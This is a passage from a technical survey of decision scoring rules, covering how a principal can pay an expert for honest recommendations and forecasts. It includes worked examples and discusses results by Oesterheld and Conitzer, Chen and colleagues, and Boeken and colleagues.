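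They suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk. An insurer would receive $1 for each ticket and pay $20 if the company built solar, so the organiser could calculate her maximum loss beforehand. They concede that insurers would probably want a fee. The scheme still requires every action to have a positive probability. It also assumes that traders are risk neutral, but a risk-averse trader may well refuse a fair bet that loses his stake 95 per cent of the time.

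### Scoring forecasts against something already known

Randomness is necessary only if the payment has to wait for the result of the chosen action. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer have the principal pay for forecasts of a proxy that she can observe whichever action she takes. Suppose the company has commissioned a survey of one of the two sites and kept the result secret. Advisers forecast the survey result, and the company immediately scores their forecasts against it, then builds the best project without randomizing.

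In their simulations, the principal's signal is good with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If an action's chance of success is x, the chance of a good signal is

(2/3)x + (1/3)(1 − x) = (1 + x)/3

A forecast of 0.6 for a good signal therefore implies a 0.8 chance of success. The principal combines the final forecasts with her own signal and picks an action. After about five million rounds in a system with three learning agents, her choices were as good as those of an ideal statistician who could see everyone's information.

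This depends on the strong assumptions that everyone's signals are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If the adviser and the company's surveyor relied on the same faulty map, the payment would reward the adviser for predicting the surveyor's mistake. He also earns nothing for information that has no bearing on the survey. Since the principal has a signal about only one project, the advisers must not know which one, or they will have no reason to be careful about the other. The market therefore still needs uncertainty, but about which project is tested rather than which action is chosen.

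A principal without a signal of her own can obtain one from an adviser. Wang and Pfeiffer propose giving one adviser a share of the principal's reward so that he reveals what he knows, and then asking the others to forecast his signal. The principal can also question two advisers separately and reward them for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they cannot profit by always giving the same answer. Both methods fail if the advisers collude, and the simulations did not include either. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still lists proxies as a known way around the problem, along with random choice and Boutilier's compensation payments.

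### Asking only what to do

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the 2014 article as showing that experts report honestly again exactly when the decision maker commits to choosing at random and corrects the scores for that randomness. This is right if she wants the whole table of predictions. The other half of the article shows that she can always take the best action if she accepts less information from a single expert.

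The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal takes that action, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. The expert makes no predictions about the other actions, so he has no untested predictions to lie about. He could still recommend the wrong action, and the payment has to prevent that.

The simplest form of the payment is a percentage of the realised profit. In the earlier example, a risky project has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 5, and a safe one is certain to gain 2. An expert who receives a tenth of the profit expects 0.25 from the risky project and 0.20 from the safe one, so he recommends the risky one, as the company would want.

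Paying the expert a percentage of profit works if the company judges projects by their average profit. A more cautious company would have to pay a percentage of its utility, because a risk-neutral expert with a share of the profit would recommend gambles that the company would rather avoid.

### Which principals can get an honest recommendation

Chen and colleagues ask the question for principals in general, including those who do not maximise expected utility. They assume that, given any two probability distributions over outcomes, the principal either prefers one or is indifferent. A recommendation rule is a way of paying the expert such that every recommendation that maximises his expected pay is one the principal would most prefer if she knew what he knows.

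Theorem 5.3 says that if she has at least two actions to consider, a recommendation rule exists exactly when her preferences have a subdifferentiable convex weak utility representation. Each part of this phrase has a definite meaning:

- A weak utility representation is a function G that gives a higher number to one distribution than to another whenever she strictly prefers it. If she is indifferent between two distributions, their numbers may differ.
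- G is convex if its value for a mixture of two distributions is never more than the corresponding average of their two values.
- G is subdifferentiable if at every point some flat surface touches it from below. For a convex function, this can fail only at the edges, where some outcome has zero probability.

Such a function is enough. Putting G into the McCarthy and Savage formula gives a proper scoring rule whose honest score is G. Whatever action the expert recommends, he maximizes his expected score by predicting its outcome honestly, and that expected score is G of the distribution the action leads to. He therefore recommends the action with the highest G. The principal cannot strictly prefer another action, because that action would have a higher G and the expert would have recommended it.

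The proof that she needs such a function starts from any payment that works. Let V(q) be the most the expert can expect when his recommended action leads to distribution q. V is convex for the same reason that any honest score is. If V did not represent her preferences, there would be two distributions, q₁ and q₂, such that she strictly prefers q₂ but V(q₁) is at least as high as V(q₂). An expert might believe that one action leads to q₁ and every other action to q₂. He could then recommend the action she likes less without lowering his expected payment, and because V is convex, no random mixture of actions would pay him more. This contradicts the assumption that the payment works, so V must represent her preferences.

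Convexity rules out principals who strictly prefer a random choice to every single action. For example, a council that must build a hospital in one of two towns might think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick either. A convex function cannot assign the coin toss a higher value than both towns, so no payment can reliably lead an expert to recommend it. For every principal the theorem allows, some single action is at least as good as any mixture, so the expert never needs to recommend a random choice.

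A principal who maximises expected utility always qualifies. Her expected utility is an average weighted by the probabilities, so it is linear in them and therefore convex. Using it as G in the formula cancels every term except u(ω), her utility from the outcome that occurs. The expert's prediction does not appear in the resulting payment formula, and he receives her utility, or a fixed percentage of it if she scales G down.

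### Learning more than the recommendation

An expert paid a plain percentage has a strict incentive to recommend the best action but no incentive to predict its results carefully. A company that has to arrange loans and insurance would also want to know the action's prospects. By Corollary 5.5 of the 2014 article, a payment can secure both a good recommendation and a careful prediction if the principal's preferences have a strictly convex representation, meaning one with no straight stretches. With two outcomes, the square of the chance of success is strictly convex and ranks actions correctly, and it gives Othman and Sandholm's payment from 2010.

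For more outcomes, Chen and Kash had proposed squaring the expected utility. If U is the expected utility implied by the expert's prediction, the payment is

S = 2U·u(ω) − U²

An expert whose true expected utility is V and who reports U expects a payment of V² − (V − U)², so he does best to report V. His expected payment is then V², which ranks actions correctly only if expected utilities are never negative, so we add 5 to each of the company's utilities. A large profit is now worth 15, a small profit 7 and a loss 0. The risky project has an expected utility of 7.5 and the safe one 7. The expert expects a payment of 56.25 if he recommends the risky project and 49 if he recommends the safe one, so he recommends the risky one.

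But he could instead say that the risky project has a 15/16 chance of a small profit, a 1/16 chance of a large one and no chance of a loss. The expected utility of this prediction is also 7.5, so he is paid the same as for an honest prediction whatever happens, although the company now thinks that a project with an even chance of a loss cannot lose money. Chen and Kash described the payment as quasi-strictly proper, which would give him a strict incentive to predict the chosen action's outcomes honestly. Their proof requires a strictly convex function, but with three or more outcomes the square of the expected utility is not strictly convex, because it is the same for all distributions with the same expected utility. The payment therefore gives him a strict incentive to be honest only about the project's expected utility.

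The 2014 article left open exactly when a payment can secure both an honest recommendation and an honest prediction, which preferences have a strictly convex representation, and how to share the credit among several experts who each make recommendations. For the ordinary case of a principal who maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes, it also left open which payments other than a plain percentage keep the recommendation honest, and whether any of them can elicit more than the expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer settled these last two questions in 2020 by showing that every such payment gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project.

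## 2020: honest advice must be paid in shares of the principal's utility

Oesterheld and Conitzer, computer scientists then at Duke University, presented their answer to these questions in 2020 at WINE, a conference on the economics of the internet. The proceedings contain only a one-page entry, and the theorems and proofs are in a longer version from 2021.

In the basic model, as in the 2014 article, the expert recommends an action and predicts only that action's outcome. A decision scoring rule is proper if, whatever the expert believes, he maximizes his expected payment by recommending a best action and predicting its outcome truthfully.

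Suppose the company values a loss at 0, a small profit at 6 and a large profit at 12. It is considering a hydroelectric dam as well as solar and wind, and the expert believes the following:

| | Loss (0) | Small profit (6) | Large profit (12) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Hydro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Wind | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 |

Solar and hydro are equally good for the company, so recommending either is honest. But their outcomes are very different, and a company arranging a loan would want to know which kind of project it is getting.

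### Why the principal can learn only the expected utility

The argument begins by showing that solar and hydro must have the same honest score. Suppose instead that an honest expert expects 10 for recommending solar and 10.5 for recommending hydro. Another expert agrees about solar but thinks that the dam has a tiny chance of making a loss, which makes solar strictly better for the company. He can still recommend hydro and predict a small profit with certainty. If the chance of a loss is small enough, he expects almost 10.5 for this, while honest advice would earn him 10. The company could fine him heavily if the dam made a loss, but whatever the fine, lying still earns him more on average when the chance of a loss is small enough. The payment is therefore not proper. If solar had the higher honest score, the same argument would work with solar made slightly worse.

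Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the general result by comparing each action with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. An action must earn the expert at least as much as any lottery with a lower expected utility, and at most as much as any lottery with a higher one. The honest score is convex, so it changes continuously with the chance of winning the lottery. The action must therefore earn exactly as much as the lottery with the same expected utility.

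The next step is to show that the expert loses nothing by misdescribing the outcome of the action he recommends. Take a prediction halfway between solar and hydro: a 1/4 chance of a loss, a 1/2 chance of a small profit and a 1/4 chance of a large one. Its expected utility is also 6. Write V for the honest score that all actions worth 6 have in common. An expert who believes the halfway prediction and reports it expects V. But his belief is an even mixture of the solar and hydro distributions, so V is also the average of two other amounts:

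- what someone who believes the solar distribution would expect from reporting the halfway prediction
- what someone who believes the hydro distribution would expect from reporting it

Each of these people would earn V by being honest, and the rule is proper, so neither amount can be more than V. Since the two amounts average V, both must equal V. An expert who recommends solar can therefore report the halfway prediction and expect to earn exactly as much as he would by telling the truth.

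Theorem 3.1 extends this to every pair of predictions with the same expected utility, apart from some special cases. A proper payment can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal which action is best and what its expected utility is, but not to reveal anything more about its outcome. So the principal cannot reward him for an honest estimate of the variance or of the probability of a particular outcome. A company that considers bankruptcy a disaster assigns it a very low utility, and a good recommendation takes this into account, but the company cannot use the payment to find out how likely bankruptcy is.

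Adding a small reward for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the company pays the expert its full utility plus the quadratic score on his prediction. He expects 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 from solar. If he thinks the dam has a 1 per cent chance of a loss, he expects 5.94 + 0.98 = 6.92 from hydro, so he recommends the dam although solar is better. With a tenth of the accuracy reward, he would correctly choose solar, but he would still choose the dam if its chance of a loss were 0.5 per cent. A smaller reward only limits how much worse the recommended project can be. The argument requires that two actions can be arbitrarily close in value. Boeken and colleagues assume a known minimum gap between them, which allows them to elicit more information.

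The theorem does not cover an action whose expected utility is the highest or lowest possible, because there is then no better lottery, or no worse one, to compare it with. It also does not cover a prediction that gives zero probability to an outcome the expert thinks may happen. The company can fine him if an outcome he declared impossible occurs, since an honest expert would never have to pay. This would catch the lie from the end of the previous section, in which an expert reported that a project with an even chance of a loss could not lose money. But he could avoid the fine by giving the loss a one in a million chance and adjusting the other figures slightly to keep the same expected utility.

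### Why the payment is a straight line in the principal's utility

By Lemma 3.2, the payment must also be the same for outcomes that the principal values equally, again leaving aside outcomes that the expert predicts are impossible. Suppose the company doesn't care whether it earns a small profit from electricity sales or from a government subsidy. If the expert were paid more when the profit came from a subsidy, they would recommend a project likely to earn one even if it were slightly worse for the company.

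The payment can then depend only on the expected utility m that the expert reports and the utility y that the principal obtains. By Lemma 4.1, once the expert has reported m, his payment must be a straight-line function of y.

For a report of 6, this follows almost at once from the table. Solar and hydro have the same honest score, so the average of the payments after a loss and after a large profit must equal the payment after a small profit. The three payments therefore lie on a straight line.

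For a report of 8, the comparison is between two projects that are both worth 8. One has a 1/3 chance of a loss and a 2/3 chance of a large profit. The other has a 2/3 chance of a small profit and a 1/3 chance of a large one. The expert's expected payment must be the same for both. Removing a 1/3 chance of a large profit from each leaves a 1/3 chance each of a loss and a large profit in the first project, and a 2/3 chance of a small profit in the second. The payment after a small profit is therefore again halfway between the payments after a loss and a large profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's general proof works the same way, by mixing two gambles with a further outcome until both are worth m.

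The line cannot slope downwards. If it did for some report m, an expert whose best action was worth m could recommend a worse action, still report m, and expect a higher payment.

Lemma 4.1 rules out two common forms of incentive pay. One is the stock option, which pays only when the result exceeds some threshold. If the expert receives whatever the company earns above 6, his expected pay from the dam, which is worth 6 to the company, is zero. His expected pay is 1.5 from a project with a 1/4 chance of a large profit and a 3/4 chance of a loss, so he prefers that project even though it is worth only 3 to the company.

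A capped bonus has the opposite effect of an option, because it makes the expert lose from risk. If he receives the company's utility up to a maximum of 6, he expects 3 from solar and 4 from wind, so he recommends wind even though it is the worse project. If his pay rises in a straight line with the company's utility, only the average matters to him, as it does to the principal.

### The formula

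For each report m, the payment now has a slope, which can be written f(m), and a height. Let F(m) be the honest score, which is what an expert expects if his recommended action is worth m and he says so. The line must have this height at y = m, so the payment is

s = F(m) + f(m)(y − m)

By Theorem 5.1, the payment is proper if and only if F is convex, f is the slope of F (a subgradient where F has a kink), and f is never negative.

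To see that these payments work, suppose the expert recommends an action that is really worth μ and reports m. He expects

F(m) + f(m)(μ − m)

As with the formula for random choice, this is the height at μ of a line that touches the convex curve F from below. The expert's expected payment is therefore at most F(μ), which he gets by reporting μ. Because f is never negative, F never falls as μ rises, so recommending the action with the highest μ maximizes his expected payment.

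Conversely, if the payment is proper, an expert whose action is worth μ cannot gain by reporting m instead, so F(μ) ≥ F(m) + f(m)(μ − m) for every μ and m. By definition, f is then a subgradient of F, and a function with a subgradient everywhere is convex.

A simple example is F(m) = m²/2, whose slope is f(m) = m. The payment is then

s = my − m²/2

Suppose the company has dropped the dam and is choosing between solar, worth 6, and wind, worth 4. The expert's options include the following:

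| Recommendation | Reported value | True value | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6 | 6 | 6 × 6 − 18 = 18 |
| Solar | 8 | 6 | 8 × 6 − 32 = 16 |
| Solar | 4 | 6 | 4 × 6 − 8 = 16 |
| Wind | 4 | 4 | 4 × 4 − 8 = 8 |
| Wind | 6 | 4 | 6 × 4 − 18 = 6 |

The expert earns the most on average by advising honestly. If he recommends an action worth μ and reports its value as m, his expected payment is μ²/2 − (μ − m)²/2, so an error in the report costs him half the error squared. Overstating or understating solar's value by 2 costs him 2. Recommending wind costs him at least 10, whatever value he reports for it.

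The payments in the table are far too large for a project worth 6, but the company can multiply them all by the same small number without changing which report is best. If it divides them by 100, the expert earns an average of 0.18 for honest advice, receiving 0.54 after a large profit and owing 0.18 after a loss. As before, a fixed fee can keep him from owing money.

Like Chen and Kash's squared expected utility, this payment works only if the expected utilities are never negative. If the best action were worth −1 and another −3, the formula would give the expert 0.5 for the better action and 4.5 for the worse one, because the line slopes downwards when m is negative. The company can either add a constant to all its utilities or use a function that always slopes upwards, such as F(m) = eᵐ. This gives the payment eᵐ(1 + y − m), which works for any expected utility.

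### Selling shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe these payments as a sale of shares. Each share pays the expert $1 for each unit of utility the principal obtains. In the formula s = my − m²/2, an expert who reports m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them. The slope f(m) is always the number of shares he receives, and the rest of the formula is the price he pays or, if it is positive, a fee he receives.

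A company could therefore replace the formula with a price list. Suppose the first share costs $0.50, the second $1.50, the third $2.50, and so on. The expert recommends a project and buys as many shares as he likes. If he recommends solar, each share is worth $6 to him, so he buys the six that cost less than that. He pays $18 for shares worth $36, so he expects to gain $18, as in the table. If he bought eight, the last two would cost $6.50 and $7.50, and he would lose $2 on them. If he recommends wind, each share is worth only $4, so he buys four and expects to gain $8.

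His purchase shows the company roughly what he thinks the project is worth. Someone who buys exactly six shares must value each at between $5.50 and $6.50. The range narrows if the company sells smaller fractions of a share with smaller price steps. If the price rises continuously, reaching $q when he holds q shares, he stops buying exactly when the price equals his estimate.

Theorem 5.4 generalizes this. The total price can depend only on the number of shares, because if two reports gave the expert the same number at different prices, he would always choose the cheaper one. The payment is proper if and only if, however many shares the expert holds, the price of the next share equals the value at which an honest expert would stop buying at that number. Theorem 5.5 gives the total price as the sum of the prices of these small purchases.

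The expert can also start with some shares, for which the principal may charge or pay him a fixed amount, and then buy more or sell some back. He can sell all his shares but cannot go below zero by short selling, which would give him a position that pays more when the project does worse.

The company must also charge the same prices whichever project he recommends. If it sold shares at a third of the listed price when he recommended wind, he would buy 12 for $24. They would be worth $48 to him, so he would gain $24, more than the $18 he could make from solar.

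McCarthy's sale of the business to the weatherman was meant to pay for research. Here the expert already has all his information. His shares give him a reason to recommend the best project, and their rising price leads him to reveal what he thinks it is worth.

### How the earlier rules fit in

The 2014 construction of Chen and colleagues, in which the honest score is a convex function G that ranks distributions as the principal does, already contains all these payments. Suppose G(p) = φ(U), where U is the expected utility of the prediction p, and φ is convex and increasing. The component of G's slope for an outcome with utility y is φ′(U)y, and the formula becomes

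S = φ(U) + φ′(U)(y − U)

This is the formula of Theorem 5.1, with φ as F and φ′ as the number of shares. Chen and Kash's squared expected utility rule, 2U·u(ω) − U², doubles the payments in the solar and wind example. Oesterheld and Conitzer added the proof that no other rules work for a principal who maximises expected utility.

Their result also partly answers a question that Chen and colleagues left open, which is which preferences have a strictly convex representation. Such a representation would let the principal learn the whole distribution of outcomes. None exists if she maximises expected utility and there are three or more possible outcomes, because any convex function that ranks distributions as she does must be constant across those with the same expected utility. This follows from the same argument that showed solar and hydro must earn the expert the same amount.

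With only two outcomes, the expected utility determines the distribution, so the problem disappears. Othman and Sandholm's 2010 rule uses F(p) = p², where p is the reported chance of success and the utility y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The slope is 2p, so the payment is 2py − p², which is 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. The expert is therefore buying 2p shares for p².

Othman and Sandholm's general conditions were that the payment after a success is always larger than after a failure, and that the slopes of the two payments have the ratio (p − 1)/p. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a further condition is missing. The payment after a success must also rise with the reported chance. For example, consider a rule that pays 3 + (1 − p)² after a success and p² after a failure. It satisfies both of the original conditions. But an expert who believes p and reports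 q expects

4p − p² + (q − p)²

so an honest report earns him the least of all. In terms of shares, the rule gives him 4 − 2p of them, so he gets fewer the more highly he values the project. A price list on which the price of each further share rises cannot have this effect.

Theorem 5.1 rests on a more general result from Frongillo and Kash (2012), *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, which covers every situation in which someone reports private information and the expected reward is a straight-line function of the truth. In these situations, honesty is optimal exactly when the reward is a convex function plus its slope times the difference between truth and report. Ordinary scoring rules are one instance, and Chen and Kash's formula for a principal who chooses at random is another. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main difficulty was proving Lemma 4.1, which shows that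 a decision scoring rule meets this requirement.

Another instance is Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem about selling goods. A buyer privately knows what a unit of some good is worth to him. He has a reason to report this value honestly only if the quantity he receives never falls as his reported value rises, and the quantities then determine the prices, up to a constant. An expert with a decision scoring rule is like this buyer. The good is a share in the project, and its value to him is the expected utility of the action he recommends. The only difference is that the expert can raise this value by recommending a better action.

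Frongillo and Kash also cover cases in which the principal asks only for a summary of someone's beliefs, such as an average. Their Theorem 4.5 requires the convex function to be straight across all beliefs that lead to the same report, but allows it to slope. Suppose the company has already decided on solar and asks only for the project's expected utility. It could pay the forecaster an extra dollar after a loss without affecting his report, because he cannot make a loss more likely. An adviser who chooses the project can make a loss more likely by choosing solar, and with the same extra payment he would expect 50 cents more from solar than from the dam, although both are worth 6. When advice determines the action, the convex function must therefore be level across these beliefs.

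### When the principal has information of her own

In the full model, the principal privately learns something before she acts. For example, the company may be waiting for a survey that will show whether its site is windy or calm. The expert doesn't know the result, so he recommends one project for each possible result. He also predicts the survey result and what would follow from each recommendation.

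The company can reward the survey prediction with any ordinary strictly proper score, because no advice can change what the survey finds. So the company can learn the expert's whole probability distribution for the survey, even though it can learn only expected utilities for the projects.

For the recommendations, it sells separate shares for each survey result. A "windy" share pays $1 per unit of the company's utility if the survey shows that the site is windy, and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these Arrow-Debreu shares, after the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who studied claims that pay only in particular circumstances.

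Suppose the expert thinks that the site has a 1/4 chance of being windy. In that case he would recommend wind, with an expected utility of 8. If it is calm he would recommend solar, with an expected utility of 4. A windy share is worth 1/4 × 8 = 2 to him, and a calm share 3/4 × 4 = 3. Their simplest payment of this type is

Q(e) + M(e)·y − ½Σ(Q² + M²)

where e is the survey result, Q(e) is its reported probability, M(e) is the reported value of a share that pays only in that case, and the sum runs over all possible results. The terms in Q are a quadratic score for the survey prediction. The terms in M mean that the expert buys two windy shares and three calm ones for a total of 6.5, and expects to gain 6.5 from them.

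If he recommended a project worth only 4 for a windy site, a windy share would be worth 1 to him instead of 2, and his expected gain from the shares would fall from 6.5 to 5. Since he holds both kinds of shares, he has a reason to give good advice for both results. The company can recover the expected utility of each recommendation by dividing the value of the share by the probability of the survey result, unless the expert considers that result impossible. For a windy site, it divides 2 by 1/4 to get 8.

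The price of windy shares can also depend on how many calm shares he holds. But the total cost of a given holding must not depend on the order in which he buys. Otherwise, he might profit without giving useful advice, by buying shares in one order and selling them back in another.

### What "the only payments" means

It is not quite true that every proper payment gives the expert a stake in the outcome. A fixed fee is proper too, and it fits the formula with F constant and no shares, but it gives the expert no reason to recommend the best project. The theorem covers payments of very different strengths:

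| Honest score F(m) | Shares held | Reason to recommend the best action? | Reason to report its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No | No |
| m/10 | 1/10 | Yes | No |
| 10(m − 5) if m is above 5, otherwise 0 | 10 or 0 | Only if it is worth more than 5 | Only whether it is worth more than 5 |
| m²/2, with m never negative | m | Yes | Yes |

The m/10 payment is the plain percentage that Chen and colleagues suggested. The offer below it in the table is ten shares at $5 each. An expert who thinks even the best project is worth less than $5 a share buys none, so he has no financial stake in which project the company builds. The company could fix this by first giving him one free share.

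A proper payment therefore gives the expert a strict reason to recommend the best action only if he holds a positive number of shares whenever he reports an expected utility above the lowest possible. If he holds none when he reports some value m, the honest score must be constant below m. An expert whose best action is worth m could then recommend any worse action without losing anything.

The theorem sets no minimum number of shares. If the expert cares only about his payment, a millionth of a share is enough to make him prefer the best project. In practice, such a small stake would be of little use, because even a tiny outside interest in the decision would outweigh it. A principal who is unsure about the expert's other interests needs to give him a larger stake.

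The payment is also a straight line in the principal's utility only for a risk-neutral expert. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring rule proper for a risk-neutral expert may not be proper for a risk-averse one. Suppose the expert values a sum of money by its square root and holds one plain share. He must choose between solar, which has an even chance of yielding 12 or 0, and a project certain to yield 5. Solar is better for the company, but it is worth only ½√12 ≈ 1.73 to him, compared with √5 ≈ 2.24 for the certain 5, so he recommends the worse project.

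The classical remedy of paying the expert the sum he values at his score still works. He values money at its square root, so the company would pay him the square of its utility. Solar would then give him an even chance of $144 or nothing, which he values at 6, and the other project would give him a certain $25, which he values at 5, so he would recommend solar. The payment's value to him is still linear in the company's utility, although the dollar amount is not.

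## After 2020: eliciting more than the expected utility

The 2020 theorem rules out any payment that always secures the best recommendation and also gives the expert a strict incentive to describe its outcome fully. It leaves open how much worse the recommendation must get if the principal insists on the description. It assumes that the expert might hold any belief, that he knows the principal's utility function, and that she pays him on the result of a single trial. Relaxing any of these assumptions lets her learn more.

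### The price of a small accuracy bonus

Suppose the company pays the expert c times its utility, plus ε times the quadratic score on his prediction p:

c·u(ω) + ε(2p(ω) − Σp²)

If the action he recommends has expected utility U and really leads to the distribution P, he expects

cU + εΣP² − εΣ(P − p)²

His prediction appears only in the last term, so whatever he recommends, he does best to describe its whole distribution honestly. He then recommends the action with the highest cU + εΣP². With m possible outcomes, ΣP² lies between 1/m, when all are equally likely, and 1, when one is certain. A more predictable action can therefore earn him at most ε(1 − 1/m) extra, while each unit of utility he sacrifices costs him c. It follows that the action he recommends is worse than the best one by at most

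ε(1 − 1/m)/c

With c = 1, ε = 0.01 and four outcomes, this comes to 0.0075.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 0, 0.493, 0.507 and 1. One action leads to each of them with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.5, and another is certain to yield 0.493. The expert expects 0.5025 from recommending the first action and 0.503 from recommending the second, so he recommends the second and the company loses 0.007 in expectation.

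With only two outcomes, the loss disappears once c is at least 2ε. This is the 2010 success bonus expressed in different units. With three or more outcomes, no ratio of c to ε eliminates the loss.

The incentive for accuracy is strict but may be tiny. Suppose the company's utility is its profit in dollars, it gives the expert 1 per cent, and it will tolerate a recommendation up to $10,000 worse than the best. With four outcomes, ε can then be at most about $133. An expert who shifts ten percentage points of probability from one outcome to another loses $2.67. That might be enough to make him report accurately if he already knows the answer, but hardly enough to make him check his figures. To make accuracy worth more, the company has to give him a larger share or tolerate worse recommendations.

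### Projects that are never nearly equal

Boeken and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work had treated as one. The first is that the forecast is correct about the action taken. The second is that the score is compatible with the principal's utility, meaning that the forecasts that earn the expert the most also serve the principal best. An expert who gets the company to build the worse project and predicts its result perfectly satisfies the first property but not the second.

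Their Theorem 4 gives a payment with both properties. It assumes that the utility and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1, and that the principal knows a number Δ such that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. She pays

utility + Δ × accuracy score

If the expert recommends a worse action, he loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy, so he recommends the best one. If the accuracy score is strictly proper, he also has a strict incentive to predict that action's whole distribution honestly. His forecasts for the other actions remain untested.

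This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, because the two results cover different sets of beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof relies on an expert who thinks the dam is worse than solar by an arbitrarily small amount, and Theorem 4 assumes there is no such expert. The accuracy reward shrinks towards zero as the known gap does.

The assumption is stronger than the proof requires, because only near-ties with the best action matter. Two poor projects can be equally bad without causing a problem, and if two projects tie for best, the expert will pick the more predictable one, which is still an honest recommendation. The definition of compatibility is also slightly too strong. It requires the forecasts that maximize the expert's pay to be exactly those that maximize the principal's utility. But with a strict accuracy score, an expert who recommends the best action and misdescribes it maximizes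 her utility without maximizing his pay. The principal only needs the forecasts that maximize his pay to maximize her utility, and they still do.

It is harder to see how she would know Δ before hearing the advice. Boeken and colleagues suggest she might in decisions about whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation. But high stakes don't guarantee a gap. An operation that might cure or kill the patient can be worth almost the same on average as doing nothing, and this is when the patient most needs a surgeon's advice. The gap must also exist in the expert's beliefs, whatever the true odds are. If she is wrong about the gap, the recommended action still can't be worse than the best by more than Δ, by the same reasoning as for the small bonus.

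A gap also appears if beliefs are coarse. If the expert's probabilities are all whole percentages and the utilities are whole numbers, any two expected utilities are either equal or at least 0.01 apart. The bonus with c = 1, ε = 0.01 and four outcomes can only outweigh differences of up to 0.0075, so this expert always recommends a best action.

No gap would be needed if the expert ranked his options lexicographically, comparing them first by the principal's expected utility and using the accuracy score only to break ties. He would then always recommend a best action and describe it honestly. The 2020 theorem doesn't exclude this because it assumes that the expert's reward is a single number. Money can't reproduce this ranking for an expert who cares only about his total pay, because he would accept some small loss in the principal's utility to get a larger accuracy bonus.

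### When the principal does not follow the best-action rule

The payments so far rely on the principal taking the action that the advice favours. Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues shows that if she might use any decision rule, an expert paid by an ordinary accuracy score may profit by lying about the project the company builds, whereas in 2010 he could profit by lying about the one it turned down.

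For example, suppose the company's board thinks that any forecast above 95 per cent is too good to be true. It builds solar if the expert reports a chance of profit from solar of 95 per cent or less, and otherwise builds wind. The expert is certain that solar would make a profit and gives wind an even chance. If he says so, the board builds wind and he expects a quadratic score of 0.5. If he reports 95 per cent for solar, the board builds it and he receives 0.995.

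Choosing a project at random doesn't help unless the company also adjusts the payments for the probability of each choice. If the board follows its rule 95 per cent of the time and builds the other project otherwise, the expert expects about 0.53 from an honest report and 0.97 from the same lie. The proof of Theorem 2 works in the same way. For any score that pays more for some honest forecasts than for others and meets a mild condition on the amounts, it constructs a decision rule under which a particular false report gives the expert an easier event to predict.

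### Paying for accuracy without rewarding predictability

The expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of profit and f is the forecast. Only the second term gives the expert a reason to steer the principal's choice. Boeken and colleagues propose charging the expert only for the first term, which they call the divergence between the forecast and the truth. This divergence is zero for every honest forecast, however uncertain the event.

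The principal doesn't know p, so she has to estimate the divergence from results. One result is not enough, but two are. If the company builds n solar farms and a fraction p̂ of them make a profit, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

For two farms, a little algebra reduces this to the product of the two forecast errors. Count a profit as 1 and a loss as 0, and write y₁ and y₂ for the results. The penalty is then

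(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)

If the results are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is (p − f)². An expert who forecasts a 0.4 chance of profit faces the following penalties:

| Results | Penalty | Probability if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two profits | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One of each | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Two losses | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A negative penalty is a payment to him. If his forecast is right, his penalty averages zero over the three cases. The same holds for any other honest forecast, so he has nothing to gain by getting one project built instead of another. This makes him a neutral reporter, meaning that his expected score from an honest forecast doesn't depend on which action the principal takes. Zero-sum scoring, which needs several experts, is meant to achieve the same property.

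By Theorem 5, the divergence gives the expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action that has some chance of being taken, if it comes from a strictly proper score. This holds under any decision rule for which a correct forecast exists, including the suspicious board's. The expert now expects a penalty of zero for honesty and 0.05² = 0.0025 for reporting 95 per cent.

A strictly proper score based on one result can't give every honest report the same expected score, because the honest expected score always curves upwards as a function of the expert's probability p. With two results, the expected score for a fixed forecast f can itself be a curve, such as the parabola −(p − f)². This is zero at p = f and negative everywhere else, so every honest report has an expected score of zero and every misreport loses money on average.

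A neutral reporter has no reason to recommend the best action either, but the principal can add one. For any number of possible outcomes, average the expert's quadratic scores on the two trials and deduct 1 if both trials have the same outcome. Two independent trials match with probability ΣP², which is exactly the honest score, so the deduction cancels it on average. If the company pays c times its average utility plus ε times this corrected score, the expert expects

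cU − εΣ(P − p)²

The expert recommends the best action and honestly predicts its whole distribution. Unlike the small bonus, this does not make the recommendation worse, however large ε is, and it does not require a known gap between the company's projects.

The method does need two independent trials of the same action. A hospital that gives one drug to many patients has them, but a company can't build the same dam twice. It could build two solar farms, but their results aren't independent if both depend on the same subsidy law. When the results are dependent, the expected penalty is (p − f)² plus their covariance, which measures how far they move together. If both farms always succeed or fail together, the covariance is p(1 − p) and the penalty is the ordinary squared error again. With partial dependence, the expert would still favour projects whose results move together less.

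Boeken and colleagues compare their method with dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action. That correction requires the principal to know the probability or to have an unbiased estimate of the corrected score, and Boeken and colleagues are unsure whether such an estimate exists. Their own estimate of the divergence doesn't use the probabilities, but it requires at least two observations of each action. If the company chooses at random and tries wind only once, it can't calculate the wind part of the estimate.

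### Keeping the utility function secret

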